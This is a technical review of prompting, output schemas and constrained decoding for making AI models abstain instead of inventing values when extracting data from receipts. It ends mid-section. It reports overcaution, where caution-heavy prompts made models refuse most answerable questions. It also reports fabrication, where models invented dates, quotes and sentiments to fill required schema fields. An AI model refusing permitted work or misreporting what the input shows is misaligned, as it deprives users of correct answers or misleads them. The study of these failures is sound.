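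The prompt that worked for GPT-4o failed on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the confidence target reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a target of 100%, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions with 13 of the paraphrases, and on every question with the best one. The paraphrases kept the meaning and the answer format, so a developer who tried only the original prompt could have wrongly concluded that Gemma can't follow a confidence target.

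General appeals to caution can prevent more right answers than wrong ones. In another part of the study, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." Every question did have a correct option. GPT-4o's share of right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%, and its share of wrong ones from 36.3% to 13.4%. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

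### Checking the evidence first

Asking whether the image can support an answer has a much larger effect than asking for careful reasoning. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested this on 300 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. In one condition, the models received only the image and the question. In the other, the prompt began with "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" The models had to reply yes or no.

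| Model | Unanswerable: abstained when asked directly | Unanswerable: said "no" to the check | Answerable: answered when asked directly | Answerable: said "yes" to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 100% | 90.1% |

All three models went from missing most unanswerable questions to catching nearly all of them, but Claude Haiku 4.5 also rejected more than 60% of the answerable ones. On questions about reading text and symbols, the closest to receipts, it accepted only 6 of the 21 answerable questions, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 18. The word "reliably" may have set a stricter standard for some models than for others.

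The check seems to get the model to use information about answerability that it already has but doesn't use when answering directly. He and Chen used the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and this worked almost equally well under both prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.90 for direct answering and 0.92 for the check.

A yes-or-no check doesn't produce the date or the total, so the expenses program would need another call to get them. Madhusudhan and colleagues combined the check and the answer in one call, with a prompt that made Sonnet 4.5 consider what evidence was present and what was missing before it answered or abstained. On the MMMU subset, this raised accuracy on unanswerable questions to 62.8%, well above the result with the strong clause, and accuracy on answerable ones was 64.3%, slightly higher than with the standard prompt.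 On documents, the model caught 82.8% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 67.3% to 46.4%. Receipts are far shorter than these documents, but accuracy could fall on them too, so a developer should test for this before adopting the prompt.

### Examples, tone and earlier turns

The little evidence on worked examples comes from text-only tests. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) tested several prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, using questions about when things happened. Adding what the paper calls negative examples made the model abstain more often, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have. Even positive examples led to more "No Answer" replies on an easy test set. For the receipts, it would be sensible to include an example with a readable date alongside one with a torn date, then check whether the model abstains too often.

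A prompt's tone can outweigh the rest of its content. In a text-based test of agents that use software tools, *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that a caution-first prompt raised over-abstention in Gemini 3 Flash from 9.8% to 86.3% of 51 cases.

Earlier messages in the conversation can also affect abstention. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave text models a claim before they saw evidence that didn't settle the question. When the claim appeared as a confident statement by the assistant, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points and gpt-oss's fell by 6.7. When a user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss's abstention rate rose by 41.3 points. The user's message also asked for confirmation, so some of those abstentions may only mean "I can't confirm that". If a developer asks a model to recheck a date in the same conversation, the model's earlier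 confident answer is still in the context and could make it less likely to abstain. A fresh call might avoid this.

### A second call that reviews the first

Madhusudhan and colleagues built reviewer systems in which one model call answers the question and a second, the reviewer, judges the answer against the question and the evidence. They told the reviewer to "actively look for flaws" and that "incorrect approval is worse than abstaining". In the one-pass version, the reviewer either approves the answer or replaces it with "I Don't Know". In the other version, it can also return the answer with comments, for up to three rounds, and the system abstains if the two calls still disagree.

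Without the strong clause, one pass raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on unanswerable MMMU questions from 1.2% to 82.9%. But its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%, and the system abstained on about half of them. GPT-5's accuracy fell less on answerable questions, from 68.3% to 53.6%, and rose from 4.9% to 61.7% on unanswerable ones. Part of the drop on answerable questions comes from the design, because a one-pass reviewer that finds a wrong answer can't correct it and has to abstain.

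Allowing revisions partly fixed this for GPT-5. Its accuracy on answerable MMMU questions recovered to 59.1%, but its accuracy on unanswerable ones dropped to 45.8%, perhaps because the extra rounds helped the first call produce answers that looked better supported. Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from the extra rounds. With Qwen 2.5, the reviewer systems did no better than random abstention on the MMMU subset.

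Reviewing also takes at least two calls per question, and a good prompt scored higher with one. On the adapted Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.334 on the MMMU subset with the evidence check, against 0.287 for the best reviewer system. On documents, its best single-call prompt scored 0.430, against 0.383 for the best reviewer system. A reviewer may still be better where wrong answers are very harmful and a clerk can handle many abstentions. In an office where few receipts lack a date, most of the extra abstentions would probably be on readable receipts.

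### Does better abstention require training?

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that effective abstention requires training rather than better prompts or more agents. Their main evidence is that no system exceeded 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and that the best system scored far below their estimate for human experts.

This claim is too strong given the study's own results. The evidence check raised Sonnet 4.5's score on unanswerable MMMU questions from 1.2% to 62.8% without lowering its accuracy on the answerable ones. The 65% bar also measures knowledge as much as abstention. Sonnet 4.5 answered only 60.6% of the answerable MMMU questions correctly when it never abstained, so perfect abstention would not have lifted it over the bar. The estimate for human experts is extrapolated from other benchmarks. The study also didn't train any models, so it doesn't directly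 compare training with prompting.

He and Chen trained models on questions from their own benchmark and two other datasets. Qwen2.5-VL-3B made the right choice between answering and abstaining 56.7% of the time when asked directly, 74.7% with the yes-or-no check and 86.3% after training. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 59.3%, 83.4% and 88.7%. Training beat the yes-or-no check on questions similar to the training data, though by only 5 points for the larger model. GPT-5.4-mini reached 89.7% with the check alone. On TUBench, a benchmark not used in training, the trained 3B model scored 56.8%, compared with 53.3% for the untrained one.

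The most promising first prompt for a developer using a cloud model is an evidence check that names likely gaps, such as a torn edge or a blurred digit. It needs testing on both readable and damaged receipts, and retesting whenever the model changes, because the same wording made one model abstain too often and had almost no effect on another.

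## Output schemas with a "cannot determine" value

You can prompt the model to abstain, but the expenses program reads JSON, so the schema needs a place to record the abstention. The three schemas below have fields for the date, the total and the payment method. The payment method is an enum, meaning its value must come from a fixed list, and some receipts don't show it.

The first version requires all three fields and has no escape value:

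```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "date": {"type": "string"},
    "total": {"type": "number"},
    "payment": {"type": "string", "enum": ["cash", "card"]}
  },
  "required": ["date", "total", "payment"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model has to write something for every field, and the last line rules out extra fields such as a comment. Because the date is free text, the model could write "torn off" there, but the total has to be a number and the payment has to be "cash" or "card". Downstream code can check that the date exists in the calendar and that the total is positive, but an invented date such as 14 March would still pass.

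The second version changes only the properties:

```json
"properties": {
  "date": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
  "total": {"type": ["number", "null"]},
  "payment": {"type": "string",
              "enum": ["cash", "card", "cannot_determine"]}
}
```

The model can now abstain on one field and answer the others. The code has to check each field for an escape value before using it and, if it finds one, ask for a new photograph or pass the receipt to a clerk. All three fields stay on the required list so the model can't omit one. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to its schema feature, says every field must be on that list and suggests null for values that may be missing.

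A null date could mean that the date is absent, that the print is illegible, or that the model didn't check for it. These cases need different remedies, and only the third calls for another request to the model.

Developers also mark missing fields in different ways. In *VAREX*, a benchmark of government forms, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) ask for null. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) uses an empty string, and the invoice prompt in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) tells the model to omit the field. Code that checks only for null would miss the other two. In *ExtractBench*, a test of data extraction from PDFs, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) score null and an omitted field as different states, which lets them distinguish a model that overlooked a value from one that invented a value.

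Default values are worse because they look like data. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer told GPT-5.2 to leave invoice fields at their defaults if it found nothing meaningful. Given empty input, the model returned a filled-in invoice. Another user pointed out that the 1970 in the invoice looked like the default the developer had asked for. The developer saw this in OpenAI's web playground but couldn't reproduce it through the API.

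The third version replaces each field with a small object. For the date, it looks like this:

```json
"date": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "evidence": {"type": "string"},
    "status": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["read", "cannot_determine"]},
    "reason": {"type": "string",
               "enum": ["none", "not_printed", "cut_off",
                        "illegible", "conflicting"]},
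    "value": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["evidence", "status", "reason", "value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

For the torn receipt, the model could write "top edge torn, first visible line is the cashier's name" as evidence, followed by "cannot_determine", "cut_off" and null. The reason codes serve the same purpose as Tripathi's. A clerk can compare the evidence with the image, though the model can invent evidence too.

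This version also allows contradictions, such as "cannot_determine" next to a value of 14 March. The code should treat any contradiction as an abstention. Alternatively, the schema can use the keyword anyOf to offer two objects, one with a value and one with a reason. A reply in the forum thread recommends this, with "insufficient_info" as the second option. OpenAI doesn't allow anyOf at the top level of a schema, so it has to go inside a field.

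### Why field order matters

A model writes JSON fields in order. If the value comes first, the model chooses a date before it describes the evidence, and may then write the description to justify that date. If the evidence comes first, the model can use its description to choose the status and value.

Lin (2026) tested a similar change on text in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*. The task was to sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names. Adding a required reasoning field before the category raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 77.1% to 97.9% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 53.8% to 77.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.5 points even though its built-in reasoning mode was already on. Models that already scored close to 100% had no room to improve. The experiment didn't involve images or abstention, but the same order seemed to help in Madhusudhan and colleagues' evidence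 check.

The order of fields in a schema is easy to get wrong. The format in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a text-only study of small models, puts the decision to answer or abstain first, followed by the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning, which comes too late to affect the decision. OpenAI's API keeps to the order in the schema, but according to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, Gemini may not unless the developer sets the separate propertyOrdering option. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced better adherence to the order, so developers should check the current behavior.

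### PhantomFill: one question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, July 2026) tested what happens when only the answer format changes. Each input was a text-only social-media post with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the replies themselves. The models had to describe how people were reacting, which the counts don't reveal.

The models answered in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was JSON with escape values, which were "insufficient_evidence" for enums and null for text and lists. The third was JSON with no escape value, and its required fields were a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. Each of the thirteen models answered 40 times in each format, except Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 53 times in each JSON format. Code scored the JSON. A language model judged the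 prose, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model invented a reaction, with the four commercial models first.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused in 39 of 53) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused in all 40) |
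| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, never when the schema allowed values such as "cannot determine", and every time when the fields were required and had no such option. With required fields, it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Only the output format changed, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the model's failure to abstain.

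No other model shifted nearly as much as GPT-5.5. Usman presents the form itself as the cause of the hallucinations, but eight of the nine open-weight models already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the required fields could hardly increase the rate. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better in JSON than in prose. PhantomFill shows that a schema can stop a model from abstaining when it otherwise would, but GPT-5.5 is the only dramatic example.

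Escape values worked for GPT-5.5 and, in most trials, for Opus 4.8. Eight of the nine open-weight models still invented a reaction at least 92% of the time. Gemma 4 26B did so less often, falling from 88% in prose to 60% with the escape value, so Usman's statement that all nine ignored it is too strong. The study also included posts with three real replies that agreed with each other, which models should have been able to answer. Usman doesn't report how often models chose the escape value on those posts, so the results don't show whether it made them abstain too often.

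### When the schema overrides the prompt

Usman then added an instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and told the model to say explicitly when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, the same instruction had cut invented reactions in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Phi-4's rate of invented reactions fell from 100% to 0% because it filled the form with nulls, which the schema didn't allow. Opus 4.8 resisted inventing reactions with or without the instruction. Each model had only 10 trials, so even 10 inventions out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of about 72%.

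Lin found a related conflict between the prompt and the descriptions that a schema can attach to its fields. When the prompt defined the categories correctly but the schema mixed them up, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73%, and Haiku 4.5's from 52.5% to 7%. GPT-4.1 lost only 3 points. Both studies are small and text-only, but they suggest that a prompt that worked well in prose can fail once a schema is added. A developer who tuned an abstention prompt in a chat window should test it again with the final schema.

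### Enums, strings and the customer who wasn't heard

A second set of inputs consisted of 20 support tickets that gave details such as priority and number of previous contacts, but had "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. The required fields were the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quote. As before, GPT-5.5 invented nothing when it answered in prose or had escape values, but it invented something in every trial with required fields.

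GPT-5.5 invented answers more often in some fields than in others. It chose a sentiment such as "frustrated" in all 20 trials, apparently because the ticket had a high priority and a history of contacts. It invented complaints in 3 trials and never invented a quote, writing "no quote available" in the text field instead. An enum without a value such as "cannot determine" doesn't allow such a reply. Neither would the payment method in the first receipt schema, or the total, which has to be a number.

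Some of these "inventions" are closer to forced guesses. A customer with three previous contacts may well be frustrated, and the permitted outputs gave the model no way to mark that answer as a guess. The distinction matters little to a business, because a guess looks the same in the database as a value read from the input.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the tickets in any format, although Sonnet 4.6 had invented the reactions of a crowd in 90% of trials with required fields. Usman suggests that models may be trained to treat attributing invented words to one person as more harmful than summarizing a crowd. Alternatively, the request for a verbatim quote may have made the missing evidence more obvious. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a model's record on one form doesn't predict its behavior on another. When the tickets included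 the transcript, all four commercial models filled in every required field correctly.

### The cost of refusals that break the format

Haiku 4.5 has the best score in the last column of the table because, in all 40 trials, it explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form honestly instead of filling it in. A person would find that helpful, but a program expecting JSON would report an error. Usman calls this problem the "refusal tax". Of all the combinations of model and JSON format, only GPT-5.5 with escape values invented nothing and produced no broken output.

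Some products return the same kind of error themselves. Snowflake's *Cortex COMPLETE Structured Outputs* lists required fields that don't appear in the document as a possible cause of a validation failure. An error is safer than an invented date, but it looks much like one caused by a cut-off response, so it doesn't show whether a new photograph is needed.

Retrying automatically after a refusal can produce more invented answers, because the program discards refusals and keeps any answer that fits the schema. Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 trials with required fields and invented a reaction in 7. If attempts were independent, retrying up to twice after each refusal would raise the share of posts with an invented reaction from 13% to about 30%.

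On the tickets, Opus 4.8 refused in a better way, by returning valid JSON of its own design with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Code could read this reply, although it broke the required schema. The third receipt schema allows the same kind of reply, so the model can refuse without breaking the schema.

### Enforced schemas

In the tests above, the schema appeared only in the prompt, so models could refuse in prose. Usman also ran five open-weight models with constrained decoding, which made a prose refusal impossible. With required fields, four of them invented a reaction in every trial and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 98%. When the schema offered an escape value ("insufficient_evidence" or null), all five still invented a reaction in every trial.

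The models never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Qwen2.5 7B used it nine times and Llama 3.1 8B three times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. The paper's text reports a total of 203 trials, but its table shows 200. Usman concludes that the models noticed the option and didn't use it where that would have meant giving no answer. Twelve cases from two models are weak evidence for that, and controversy may have been harder to guess than sentiment.

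A larger problem is the choice of models. All five had already invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so they were unlikely to abstain in any format. The runs confirm that such models don't use an escape value just because it is available. The runs don't show how enforcement would affect a model like GPT-5.5, which abstains when it can.

PhantomFill has other limits, the most important being that it included no images. It is the work of one independent researcher, and its inputs are synthetic, in English and from only two domains. Usman reached the four commercial models through command-line tools (Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for the Claude models), which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that such instructions would make the measured effect smaller, but instructions written for a coding tool could also push a model to follow the requested format. Usman did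 not test the commercial models with an enforced schema, and their makers have since released newer models.

### Evidence from receipts and scanned forms

No published study appears to have repeated Usman's comparison on text or images. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a text-only study of ordering assistants, made a narrower comparison. It tested four open-weight models with and without a JSON schema but had no prose condition. The schema didn't increase unsafe acceptances in any of the models, and it reduced them from 13.3% to 8.3% in Llama 3.1 8B.

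*From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan et al., 2026) provides the closest evidence from images. Its benchmark, ReceiptBench, contains 10,656 real receipts and tickets and tests the extraction of 19 fields, many of which are legitimately empty. Every model was prompted to return an empty string for any field that was missing or that it couldn't identify, so none was forced to guess.

Gemini-3-Pro often didn't use the "cannot determine" value. When a receipt had no invoice number, the model often made up a plausible one, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a tendency to "satisfy the schema". When the total was missing, models sometimes added up the items instead. Such a sum might be right, but the data passed to the expenses program should show that the total wasn't printed on the receipt. Gemini had 516 hallucination errors, against 248 for a small Qwen model that the team had trained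 on receipts. The trained model more often left out values that were there, with 849 such errors. All the models used the same format, so the study can't show that the schema caused the made-up values.

Part of the training used rewards that distinguish a missing field from an overlooked one. The model earned up to 1 point for a matching value and 0.3 for correctly leaving a field empty. It earned nothing for overlooking a value and lost 0.5 for filling a field that should have been empty. In the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, this stage cut false positives for the invoice date from 410 to 128. But the rewards don't discourage guessing at a blurred total, because the total is on the receipt and a wrong reading therefore earns 0, the same as an empty string.

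Two other studies of document images describe similar errors. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) reports that models invent values particularly when fields are missing or incomplete. *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that blur, low contrast and hidden areas make a model rely on prior knowledge instead of the page. These findings suggest that a model could invent a value for either the missing date or the blurred total.

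A torn receipt may also contain the wrong date, such as a return-by date at the bottom. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested models on 750 images of synthetic bank checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 686 false dates and 304 correct ones, which they attribute to its tendency to extract everything that looks like a date. Five changes to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on dates only from 79% to 81%. Training fixed the problem on similar checks, but a trained Qwen model gave the same date, 06/05/2024, for all 400 checks from an unfamiliar source. The study shows that a model can return a well-formed date without reading the right part of the page, although it didn't test missing dates.

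Extra fields can also make valid outputs less likely. Ferguson and colleagues sent 35 PDFs to six commercial models, first with the schema in the prompt and then through the providers' own structured output modes. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some complicated schemas. Three receipt fields with four parts each are unlikely to cause trouble, but hundreds of fields could. Very small models may fail even on simple forms. In VAREX, some models with fewer than 4 billion parameters returned a copy of the schema's structure instead of the values on the form.

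### Design rules

The evidence supports the following rules, though most of it comes from text:

- Add an escape value to every field that a photograph might not settle, starting with enums and numbers. dottxt's *Optional fields*, a software company's guide, recommends making a field required if the application can't work without it. That is risky for the total, which is essential but can still be blurred. The program should require the field to be in the output and allow null as its value.
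- Use an escape value that can't be real data. Zero, an empty string and 1 January 1970 are poor choices.
- Record a reason wherever the next step depends on it. If every abstention goes to the same clerk, null may be enough.
- Put the evidence and status before the value, and check that the provider keeps that order.
- Define each field and its escape value in one place, then copy the wording to wherever the model needs it. The definition should name the date wanted, such as the date of purchase and not the return-by date.
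- Don't treat valid JSON as correct. In a text-only benchmark by Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), *The Structured Output Benchmark*, models followed the schema almost perfectly, but even the best got only 83% of the values exactly right. *When JSON Is Not Enough* recommends asking for clarification when a check fails, instead of letting software repair the output in safety-critical fields.
- Handle abstentions, safety refusals and broken output separately. OpenAI's API reports safety refusals in a field of their own, but an abstention has to fit inside the developer's schema. If a model refuses in prose, the program should pass the receipt to a clerk and not retry with the same schema.
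- Test the schema on the model that will use it, because some models ignore an escape value and others may use it too often.

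## How constrained decoding changes the choice to abstain

Constrained decoding prevents prose refusals like those Claude Haiku 4.5 gave in PhantomFill. The model can then abstain only by choosing an escape value in the schema, such as "cannot_determine", so it may abstain less often.

### From schema to mask

The payment field in the second receipt schema permits "cash", "card" and "cannot_determine". A typical constrained decoder fills it in as follows:

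1. Before generation starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. It compiles the grammar into a finite-state machine, which records what may come next at each point in the output.
2. When the output reaches the payment value, the software finds the tokens that could begin a permitted value. "cash" and "can" qualify, but "I" and "unclear" don't.
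3. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual. The decoder then applies a mask, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
4. The decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
5. The finite-state machine moves to its next state, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the JSON is complete.

The rescaling divides the probability of each allowed token t by the total for all allowed tokens:

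p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over the allowed tokens)

The mask depends only on the schema and the text written so far, so it is the same for a clear photograph and a torn receipt.

Blocking a token also blocks everything that would have followed it. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes an extreme case. The Qwen models tested begin a tool call with the character "<", which can't start a JSON object, and they stopped calling tools altogether when a schema was enforced. Similarly, if a schema has no value for "cannot determine", the probability of abstaining is zero, however clear it is that the evidence is missing.

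### How a permitted abstention becomes less likely

Now suppose the schema does include an escape value. A model must report the sentiment of replies it hasn't seen, and the permitted values are "positive", "mixed" and "insufficient_evidence". The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each answer is a single token.

| Start of the answer | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
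| Prose: "I cannot tell" | 0.55 | 0 |
| "insufficient_evidence" | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| "positive" | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| "mixed" | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The probabilities of the three allowed values add up to 0.45, so the decoder divides each by 0.45. The total probability of abstaining falls from 0.65 to 0.22. If the decoder always picks the most probable token, the answer changes from "I cannot tell" to "positive".

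The escape value is half as likely as "positive" both before and after masking, so the mask doesn't change their relative likelihood. Abstention becomes rarer because the model put most of its probability of abstaining on words that the schema blocks.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't lower the probability of a correct answer that the schema allows, provided the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. This is because the decoder divides the probability of each allowed token by a number no greater than 1. In the example, the probability of "insufficient_evidence" rises from 0.10 to 0.22.

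The arithmetic in the proof is consistent with the example, but the two use different definitions of a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues treat an answer in the wrong format as wrong, which makes sense if the program can't use it. But if the expenses program sends output it can't read to a clerk, "I cannot tell" still prevents an invented value. There, the mask has replaced many safe failures with answers that look valid.

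### Feasible mass

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible mass as the total probability on allowed tokens before masking, which is 0.45 in the example. The paper measures the distortion at each step as log(1/feasible mass), which is zero when all the probability is on allowed tokens and grows as the feasible mass shrinks. In the example, the distortion is about 0.8, using natural logarithms.

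The distortion adds up over the whole output, including the punctuation. A model that would begin "The answer is" may give very little probability to an opening brace. The decoder forces the brace anyway, and the model then has to continue from that unlikely beginning.

Feasible mass depends on the prompt as well as the schema. Suppose a better prompt makes the same model put 0.60 on "insufficient_evidence", 0.02 on abstaining in prose and 0.38 on the two sentiments. The feasible mass is then 0.98, and masking lowers the total probability of abstaining only from 0.62 to 0.61. This is a good reason to name the escape value in the prompt, even when the provider enforces the schema.

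A small text-only experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that accuracy falls when the mask blocks the labels requested in the prompt. They told four Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder allowed only other words, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy was 6 to 9 percentage points lower than when the decoder allowed the requested labels. The models usually, but not always, chose a suitable substitute.

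### A direct test on tool calls

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, August 2026) tested how masking affects abstention when the escape value is always available. In this text-only test, small Qwen3 models had to choose a software tool for a user's request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Each of 200 requests appeared twice, once with the right tool among ten candidates and once with ten unsuitable ones. The prompt explained when to answer "None".

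The models answered under three conditions. In the first, they could write freely up to 256 tokens. In the second, a stop rule ended the answer after one line. The third kept the stop rule and added a mask that allowed only the ten tool names and "None". The table shows the percentage of correct abstentions when no tool was suitable, and the percentage-point change from the first condition to the third. The last column gives the same change for requests that had a suitable tool.

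| Model and language | Free | Stop rule | Stop rule and mask | Change in abstention | Change in tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
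| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

Abstention fell in five of the six rows, and in four of those the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Where the two smaller models stopped abstaining, they mostly named an unsuitable tool instead, which they did 17 to 24 points more often than in free answers.

In Korean, the smallest model's correct abstentions changed little overall because two large effects nearly cancelled out. The stop rule cut them by 20.0 points, and the mask then raised them by 19.5. With the stop rule alone, many one-line answers ended before the model wrote anything usable. The mask forced it to write a valid answer, which was sometimes "None". A test that compared only free answers with masked ones would have missed both effects.

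Lee describes this recovery as repair rather than improvement. Across all the runs, adding the mask turned 698 wrong one-line answers into correct abstentions. Of these, 545 had no readable answer and 153 had a wrong one. None had been a correct decision that the scoring rule rejected. The mask made output readable, with no sign that it improved the model's judgment. But we can't tell what the model would have written after an unreadable answer, so some of those repairs may have completed an abstention that the stop rule cut short.

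An overall accuracy score could hide the errors a mask causes. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points with the mask, averaged over equal numbers of requests with and without a suitable tool. Some of that gain came from the 4B model, which often named several tools when unconstrained, and those answers counted as wrong. Similarly, if most of an office's receipts are complete, a mask could raise overall accuracy while making the model invent more dates for the few torn ones. The developer would notice only by scoring the torn receipts separately.

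Feasible mass partly predicted which abstentions were lost. In the 1.7B and 4B models, an abstention was more likely to disappear when the mask removed more of the first-token probability, but the smallest model showed no clear link. Low feasible mass doesn't always mean a lost abstention. In a side test with the usual chat format, the two larger models put almost all their first-token probability outside the allowed set. They tended to begin by repeating the prompt's last word, as in "tool: None". The mask blocks "tool", but the model may still output "None".

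In the main test, the models continued plain text instead of using the chat format that most products use. They were also much smaller than the models behind commercial APIs, which may adapt better to a fixed list of answers. The test is good evidence that offering an escape value isn't enough to keep models abstaining when they should, but its figures can't predict how much abstention would drop on receipts.

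### Why enforcement often looks nearly free

Other studies have found that enforcing a format does little harm. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on math, science and logic questions in four formats, including JSON. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, 36 showed that loss when the format was requested but not enforced. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the format was JSON.

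Singh and colleagues ran a smaller comparison as part of their Structured Output Benchmark. They tested three commercial models on transcripts of 115 meetings with the schema in the prompt, then repeated the test with the schema enforced. The share of exactly correct values rose from 23.7% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 19.0% to 21.2% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 18.0% to 17.3%.

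Neither study measured abstention, so neither conflicts with the results on tool calls. In a math test, the correct answer is a number that fits the schema, and the mask blocks only other ways of presenting it. Such a test can't show whether the mask has stopped a model from abstaining. The model's score may even rise, because a model that guesses instead of writing "I cannot tell" will sometimes be right. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls, where a constraint can restrict the answer as well as its presentation.

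High feasible mass, meaning that the model already puts most of its probability on tokens the schema allows, would also explain why constrained decoding does little harm. If the instruction has already led the model to write JSON, the mask changes little. PhantomFill's enforced runs differ because those models rarely abstained even in prose, which limited how far abstentions could fall.

The evidence on reasoning is less settled than these averages suggest. Reddy and colleagues used a set of 500 math problems that Lee and colleagues also used, but found the opposite split between the effects of describing a schema and enforcing it. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered the scores of six older open-weight models by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 9 to 28. The two studies used different models, schemas and scoring, and no experiment has isolated the cause.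 Scoring may account for part of the gap, because Reddy and colleagues' scores with enforcement match those from their strict test, which also required valid output.

Nguyen and colleagues found that, with the same prompt and required format, enforcing the format matched or improved average accuracy in every comparison. But many of the gains came from making answers readable to the program. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school math problems in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7% because, without enforcement, almost none of its answers had the exact format required. As with the one-line tool calls, the result depends on how the test treats answers the program can't read.

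### Reasoning before the constrained part

One remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask only to the final answer. If the model has already written that the top of the receipt is missing, "cannot_determine" should be a more likely value for the date, and the mask should distort the choice less.

Lee and colleagues turned on the models' built-in reasoning, which comes before the formatted answer. Accuracy rose significantly in 43 of 72 combinations but fell in 11, compared with formatted answers without reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version for models without built-in reasoning, in which the model writes freely until a trigger token switches the mask on. This added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

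Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't always protect the answer. When Reddy and colleagues let a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model think freely and constrained only its answer, accuracy on the math problems still fell from 63.2% to 51.2%. The evidence field in the third receipt schema is a simpler version of this approach, but the model has to write JSON from the start.

### A free answer, then a formatting call

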